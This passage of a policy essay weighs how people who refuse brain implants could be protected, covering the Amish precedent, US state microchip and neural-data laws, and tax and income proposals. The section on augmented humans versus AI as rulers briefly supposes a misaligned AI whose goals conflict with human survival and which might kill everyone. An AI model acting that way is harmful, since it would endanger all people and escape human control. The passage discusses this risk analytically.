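To rule by force, augmented people would need control of the army and police, or weapons that require few soldiers. Rival groups of augmented people might arm themselves out of the same fear of falling behind that McIntosh (2010), in *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, sees among states and firms. Bostrom's confidence also depends on working institutions. Jotterand (2011), in *Beyond Humanity?*, similarly objects that Buchanan asks what a reasonably liberal and democratic society may do, although enhancement would also affect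 societies that are neither.

No evidence suggests that augmented people would want to kill or enslave the unaugmented, and in a stable democracy, people who decline are probably least likely to lose power this way. In the exchange of letters *Human vs. Posthuman* (Hughes, Bostrum and Moreno 2007), Hughes argues for solidarity among citizens whatever their biological differences. Agar answers that this ideal is worth striving for but unwise to rely on, just as it is safer to keep money in a bank than to leave it on a street corner, even if a note with your name on it may be enough to show that it is yours.

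### The Amish precedent

Some groups have declined powerful technology for generations without losing their freedom. About 400,000 Amish live in North America. Their communities decide together which tools to accept, and most don't own cars or connect their homes to the electricity grid. They trade with their neighbours, use hospitals and rely on the same courts as everyone else. Congress exempted them from Social Security in 1965 because they look after their own elderly, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed them to end formal schooling at about 14. Their population doubles roughly every twenty years.

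This shows that a rich society can tolerate people who refuse much of what made it rich. Many Amish people also run profitable businesses, and most children raised Amish choose to stay.

Several of the conditions that let the Amish live without many modern technologies might not apply to people who declined implants. The Amish refuse as a community, so an Amish carpenter can get help and business from neighbours who live by the same rules. A paralegal in Chicago who declined an implant would probably be the only person in the office without one. The Amish also own a great deal of land, and many outsiders want the furniture and food they produce. Even so, the price of farmland has pushed many Amish men out of farming and into workshops and construction. If augmented buyers were a hundred times as productive, they could drive land prices so high that new Amish-style communities would find it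 very hard to start.

Leaving is also easier for the Amish than it might be for people without implants. A young person who leaves the Amish at 18 can learn to drive and use a computer within months. Someone who grew up without an implant might not be able to make full use of one as an adult. If so, parents who declined on a child's behalf would limit the child's later choices more than Amish parents do.

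The state gives up little by exempting the Amish, who are few and have no quarrel with their neighbours. It might be less willing to exempt people who declined enhancement if they made up a third of the population, or if the government believed that refusal weakened the country against its rivals. The Amish also have little say in national affairs, partly because most of them do not vote. They control their own lives, but other people decide on the wars, taxes and technologies that affect them. People who declined to merge could perhaps hope for something similar, though this would be a serious loss for those who wanted an equal part in running society.

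### People who refuse and people who cannot pay

Torres's opinion piece *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) predicts that a rich elite will merge with AI and leave everyone else behind, because the owners of the technology will never let the masses join them. This prediction is hard to reconcile with how technology companies make money. Mobile phones cost thousands of dollars in the early 1980s, and manufacturers became far richer by selling cheap ones to billions of people. Hughes argues that the remedy for unequal access is to expand it, as societies did with literacy and laptops.

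Implants may not get cheaper as quickly as phones, because they require surgery and surgeons' time doesn't get cheaper. Four decades after American regulators first approved a cochlear implant, the device and operation still cost tens of thousands of dollars in the United States. Fukuyama expects the poorest countries to go without, and Hossain and Ahmed add that deprived groups already struggle to be heard in public debate. If new models kept making old ones obsolete, as Sparrow fears, lower prices for older devices might not help poorer people much.

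Cheaper implants would solve the problem for people who want one and can't afford it, but would not help those who refuse. They could even leave those who refuse with fewer political allies. Suppose 20% of voters have implants, 50% want one but can't afford it, and 30% refuse. At first, the 80% without implants have reason to support higher benefits and strong rights for unaugmented people. Once a subsidy lets the 50% buy implants, the 30% lose most of their allies. The public may also have less sympathy for them, since many people regard poverty as bad luck and refusal as a choice.

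Torres quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that those who don't upgrade themselves "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". The prediction is striking because Kurzweil advocates merging with machines and is describing people who are free to refuse, though he may well be wrong about how soon this will happen.

### Augmented humans and AI as rulers

Advocates of merging might accept that augmented people would dominate those who declined, but argue that this would be better than domination by AI. Domination by augmented people would probably be safer in some respects. They would have parents, friends and newborn children without implants. They would need clean air, food and a habitable climate, so they could not make the planet unliveable for others without harming themselves. Existing laws would apply to them, and they would disagree among themselves, so some would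 probably side with people who declined. AI systems have no relatives and do not need air, food or a habitable climate, and the threat of prison would not restrain them if their goals conflicted with human survival.

However, human rulers have dangerous motives. People want status, enjoy winning, hold grudges and despise those they consider inferior. AI need not have these traits, though it may pick some up from human writing. Kinship has not always restrained people. Some slave owners in the American South owned their own children, because the law made the children of enslaved women slaves. Shared needs can also cause conflict, since augmented people would want the same houses and coastlines as everyone else.

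Augmentation could also weaken some of the restraints. Douglas suggests that enhanced people might become so different that they could no longer sympathise with the unenhanced, and imagines a businessman who suppresses his altruism to become more efficient. Hughes asks whether a society should let posthumans remove all fellow feeling for ordinary humans, and thinks the need to preserve solidarity will limit the changes it can allow. Bostrom holds that anyone who creates a being capable of taking over the world must make sure it is humane. Developers try, imperfectly, to test AI systems for dangerous tendencies before releasing them, but a clinic selling brain implants might not assess its customers' character at all.

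The range of possible outcomes is probably wider with AI than with augmented people. A reliably aligned AI with no ambitions of its own might protect people who declined enhancement better than any human elite would, while a misaligned one might kill everyone, augmented or not. Augmented rulers would be more likely to act like past human elites, whose treatment of their subjects has ranged from the welfare state to slavery but has seldom extended to killing all of them.

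The two dangers could also occur together. Augmented people who had AI to work and fight for them would keep their human ambitions but no longer need the cooperation of people who declined enhancement.

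## Legal and policy protection for people who refuse

In most countries, a surgeon who put an implant into a competent adult without consent would commit a crime, so people who decline are fairly safe from compulsion unless a government changes the law. Chile has made such a change harder by writing a right to mental integrity into its constitution. Tech Policy Press' *Why EU Policy Must Catch Up to the Neurotechnology Boom* contrasts this protection with international guidelines on neurotechnology, which are voluntary. Several American states have gone further and limited direct coercion by restricting what employers may demand. Legislators have done very little about indirect coercion, the pressure from competition alone.

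### Washington's microchip law

Washington State's HB 2303 took effect on 11 June 2026, according to LexisNexis' *Washington Joins States Limiting Employer-Mandated Worker Microchipping* (2026). The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2303* (2026) says an employer may not "request, require, or coerce" an employee or job applicant to have a microchip implanted. Workers can sue for damages, including punitive damages, and legal fees. The state senate passed the bill unanimously, although GeekWire's *Microchipped at work* reports no known case of an employer seeking such implants. The bill's sponsor, Brianna Thomas, wanted a ban in place before the practice reached the state.

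Fortune (2026) lists 13 other states with similar laws. It also reports that the Wisconsin company Three Square Market offered its staff microchip implants the size of a grain of rice in 2017. Alabama makes a violation a felony, and Nevada does not let workers get implants even if they volunteer, according to Route Fifty's *Businesses can’t require microchip implants for workers under new Washington law* (2026).

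Washington's law does not mention volunteers, so a worker who wants a chip can still get one. But an employer who encourages staff to volunteer might be making an unlawful request. This protection is useful because workers can find it hard to turn down a manager's suggestion.

### Whether the law covers a brain implant

HB 2303 defines a microchip as a device under the skin that contains a unique identification number and personal information, which someone could read with an external scanner. The definition fits an identity tag best. An implant like Neuralink's also sits under the skin and would almost certainly have a serial number. It sends brain signals wirelessly to a computer, and a court might decide that these signals are personal information and that the computer is a scanner. An employer could reply that the implant passes signals on without storing them, so it does not "contain"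 personal information.

The law's statement of purpose would help the worker, because it refers to "microchips or similar technology" and opposes employers requiring invasive procedures as a condition of employment. The law may well cover an enhancing implant, but the worker could not be sure of winning a case.

The medical exemption adds another uncertainty. It applies to devices that diagnose, monitor, treat or prevent a health condition, as long as they transmit only the information needed for that purpose. An implant that made a healthy lawyer think faster would not qualify. An employer might claim that an implant for night-shift nurses qualified because it prevented exhaustion, but the exemption would not apply if the implant also reported how hard the nurses were working.

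The law does not cover headsets. Employment Law Worldview's *Washington State Tells Employers Not to Get Under Their Employees’ Skin* notes that employers remain free to monitor workers in other ways. The law might not cover some of Merge Labs' technology either, since the proteins the company hopes to add to neurons would have no identification number.

The legislature could fix these problems by naming brain implants and headsets in the definition, but the law would still stop only direct coercion. An employer could hire the most productive applicant, or ask applicants whether they already have an implant, without requesting that anyone get one.

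### California's limits on neural data

Under California's AB 1883, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, employers may not use AI-based surveillance tools to collect neural data from employees or to infer their emotions (enacted text in GovBuddy, *AB 1883*, 2026). Neural data means information from measuring activity in the brain or the rest of the nervous system. The law makes no exception for workers who consent. This is sensible, because a worker who fears losing a job may consent to almost anything. A Californian law firm could not, for example, use an AI-based headset to bill clients for attentive minutes, a practice McCay imagined.

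But employers may still use surveillance tools to ensure safety, so a mine could probably keep a headset that detects tired workers, the first step towards compulsory stimulation in the earlier example. Some aerospace and defence work is also exempt where a federal rule or contract makes the monitoring reasonably necessary. The law seems to leave out job applicants, whom Washington's law includes, because it defines an employee as someone an employer already employs.

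The law also does not cover devices that stimulate the brain without recording from it, or implants that workers buy privately and whose data never reach the employer. A company can still set targets that only people with such devices are likely to meet.

Enforcement may be weak. Earlier versions of AB 1883 would have let employees sue (CalMatters, *AB 1883*, 2026), but a senate committee removed that right, according to the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can seek up to $500 per violation. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) warns that these penalties could add up quickly, depending on how courts count violations. A company that monitored 1,000 workers would owe at most $500,000 if each worker counted as one violation, but up to $125 million if each of 250 working days counted separately for each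 worker.

### Recommendations from Europe and the UN

The RAND Europe and Centre for Future Generations report, *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces*, addresses indirect coercion more directly than either law. According to Nexithon Technologies, the researchers held nine structured interviews with scientists and company staff in five countries. They then ran a workshop in Brussels on seven scenarios, including a neurosurgeon recovering from a stroke and a classroom of students wearing EEG headbands.

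One of the report's nine recommendations is to protect the right to refuse. The report proposes that regulators judge each use of a device by which ability it affects, who benefits, who bears the risk, and whether people can really say no. It singles out schools, workplaces and the armed forces, where people depend on those who might pressure them.

The report also concludes that no existing legal framework covers coercion in competitive settings. Medical-device rules deal with safety and data-protection rules deal with consent. Nexithon Technologies points out that neither helps a worker whose employer calls a headband optional but promotes the people who wear it. The conclusion is plausible, but the report doesn't show how much harm this legal gap causes, and it names no employer, school or military unit that uses BCIs for enhancement.

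The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on 8 September 2026. Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* focuses on systems that collect brain data, train AI on it and use the results to influence people. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists five recommendations, including protecting people from "disproportionate control" when others use their brain data in important decisions. This protection could help someone whose employer or insurer has data from their implant, but it would do less for someone who declined an implant and might lose a job because an employer took the missing data as a bad sign.

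UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. The first draft had asked them to pass whatever laws its principles required, but UNESCO recommendations are not binding. The UN Secretary-General's proposals on criminal justice, also non-binding, are mainly about compulsion. Inside BCI reports that he wants people in that setting to be able to withdraw their consent to neurotechnology. A similar rule for employment would let workers stop using a device they had accepted, but it would also have to protect their jobs when they did.

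### Bans on enhancement

A government could end indirect coercion by preventing healthy people from getting implants. People who declined would then have no augmented rivals in their own country. But people who wanted an implant for its own sake could not get one, and others would miss out on any benefits from the work those people might have done with it.

A ban would also have to separate enhancement from medicine. Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues, in *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain–Computer Interfaces*, ask for EU law to treat the two differently. This would be difficult in borderline cases, since an ambitious lawyer might persuade a doctor to diagnose a mild attention problem and fit a medical implant that also helped at work.

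Others could have the operation abroad. NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology and national security, reports that in March 2026 China became the first country to approve a brain implant for commercial use. If clinics there or elsewhere began to treat healthy foreigners, a government with a ban would have to decide what to do about residents who came home augmented. It could fine them, but it probably could not order surgeons to remove the implants.

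A ban on enhancement only in particular contests requires people to give up much less. In 2011 Duke University, in North Carolina, began treating the unauthorised use of prescription drugs to improve academic performance as cheating. A medical school could likewise make applicants switch off their implants during the entrance exam. Applicants could still use their implants for everything else, and foreign competition would not undermine the rule, because everyone who wanted a place would have to follow it. However, the school could not take away what applicants had already learned with an implant's help. The approach would fail for a software company whose foreign rivals allowed implants.

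### Discrimination law and workplace adjustments

The RAND Europe report notes that discrimination law does not yet distinguish between augmented and unaugmented people. A legislature could make it unlawful to reject people because they have no implant, and forbid employers to ask whether they have one. In 2008, the US Congress similarly barred employers from requesting genetic information or using it in hiring. But a genetic test often reveals only a risk of future illness, whereas an effective implant would improve a person's work. An employer who never asked about implants could therefore still end up hiring mostly augmented people.

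Many countries also restrict rules that apply to everyone but put a protected group at a disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them. In the earlier insurance example, the manager who raised the target from 40 claims to 46 would have to show a good reason, which might be difficult if 40 had been enough for years. A hospital that wanted the fastest available surgeon for emergencies would have a much better case. As implants improved, more employers could justify preferring people who had them. Augmented applicants would lose some jobs they would have won on performance, and many would see this as discrimination.

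An employer could also adjust the job, for example by letting a clerk who declined enhancement keep the old target or use a screen for work that colleagues do through an implant. American employers must already accommodate religious practices unless the burden on the business is substantial, a standard the Supreme Court set in 2023. That rule might protect someone who declined an implant for religious reasons, but it would not protect someone who only distrusted the manufacturer.

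Adjustments for workers who decline enhancement become more expensive as enhancement becomes more powerful. If augmented clerks process 50 claims a day and a colleague who declined processes 40, the firm loses a fifth of a clerk's normal output by keeping that colleague on full pay. If augmented clerks process 160, it loses three-quarters, and a court would probably not require the firm to keep paying the colleague in full.

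Governments can spread such costs across employers. Germany requires employers with at least 20 staff to give 5% of their jobs to severely disabled people or pay a levy. A similar quota for unaugmented people would put domestic employers under the same obligation, so firms willing to hire them would not lose out to domestic competitors. Those firms could still lose customers to foreign firms with no quota.

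### A tax on positional advantage

A tax could let people enhance but make them pay for what their rivals lose. In the earlier contest between two job applicants, the enhancement costs 15, and using it takes 30 from the other person. Suppose anyone who enhances also pays a tax of 30, which the government gives to the rival. Whatever the rival does, a person who declines then expects 50, the same as if the technology did not exist, and a person who enhances expects 35 + *g*, where *g* is the enhancement's absolute benefit. Enhancing is worthwhile only if *g* is more than 15, so people would buy the device only if they would have wanted it without any competition.

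A government could not set this tax precisely and would have to use rough averages. In the contest between ten applicants, the first to enhance gains 20.8 at the others' expense, but the last gains only 7.3, so the correct tax falls by nearly two-thirds as implants spread. It should also be lower for enhancements that help the public, and a surgeon whose implant saved patients' lives might deserve a subsidy. With a tax based on averages, some people would pay too much tax on an enhancement with large benefits.

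An annual tax on residents could cover implants from foreign clinics, provided officials could find out who had them. Competition between firms would be harder to deal with, because a country that taxed augmented labour would be at a disadvantage in exports against one that did not. The EU faces a similar problem with carbon emissions, and since January 2026 it has made importers of steel, cement and some other goods liable for the emissions from producing them abroad. But an inspector can estimate the carbon emitted in making a tonne of steel much more easily than the share of a computer program that augmented people wrote.

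The tax might also push employers towards autonomous AI, which would not be taxed. People who declined implants would then face less competition from augmented colleagues and more from AI. A government could tax the AI as well, but this would give firms another reason to move abroad.

### Free access and reversible devices

Free implants would help people who cannot afford them, but people who refuse would face more augmented competitors. A government could instead give everyone the price of an implant in cash. Poor people could then afford the device, and anyone who declined it would keep the money. A government worried about a rival country might still prefer to give away implants, because it would want more augmented workers. Free access may therefore survive international competition, even though it would do very little for people who decline.

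The RAND Europe report recommends making devices reversible, which would mainly protect people who had given in to pressure and later regretted it. Before selling an implant to healthy people, a manufacturer might have to show that surgeons could remove it safely, and set aside money for repairs and removals. More than 350 people had retinal implants from the American company Second Sight when it stopped making them in 2019, and many later struggled to get repairs. Requiring safe removal and a repair fund would raise the price of implants and might rule out some of the most powerful ones.

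Product rules like these can survive competition from places without them, because foreign manufacturers have to follow them to sell in the country. When the EU required phones to use a common charging port, Apple changed the iPhone worldwide. The rules would not bind clinics abroad that treated visiting patients, though patients might prefer devices their own doctors were allowed to maintain.

However, reversibility would remove one of the best reasons to refuse. Most people would understand why a colleague turned down a permanent brain implant, but they might be less patient with someone who would not try a removable one for six months. More rivals would accept the device, and Erler's comparison with computers would be harder to answer.

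### Income that does not depend on work

A guaranteed income would reduce the harm of losing a job to an augmented rival. Suppose the government gives 60 to each of the two applicants, whoever gets the job. The winner has 160 and the loser 60, a difference of 100 as before, so each applicant still gains by paying 15 for the enhancement. But a person who declines while the rival enhances now expects 80 instead of 20, so refusing no longer leads to poverty.

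The race may stop if the money comes from a tax on pay. Suppose the government takes 60% of the winner's 100 and divides it equally between the two. The winner ends up with 70 and the loser with 30, a difference of 40. Enhancing raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points, which is now worth 12, but it costs 15. If one person enhances anyway, the other can expect 38 on average. In this example, any tax rate above 50% would stop a purely positional race, though a rate that high might also discourage useful work.

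Augmented people could keep their implants but would pay much of the tax, and those with high salaries could move to countries where it was lower. A tax on land would be harder to avoid, and it would raise more if augmented buyers pushed up land prices. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. The dividend shows that a government can keep up payments for decades without asking people why they do or do not work, but the amount is too small to live on.

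Erler would not compensate people who abstain from enhancement out of preference. With a payment to everyone, officials would not have to judge anyone's reasons for abstaining. A universal payment might also be harder to abolish than a benefit for an unpopular minority, since augmented voters would receive it too.

If autonomous AI took over most jobs, discrimination law and workplace adjustments would protect very few people, but a guaranteed income could still support everyone. People who lived on it would depend on a government that no longer needed their work or their taxes. A constitutional guarantee would make the payments harder to cut, but people who declined enhancement would still need political allies to defend the guarantee.
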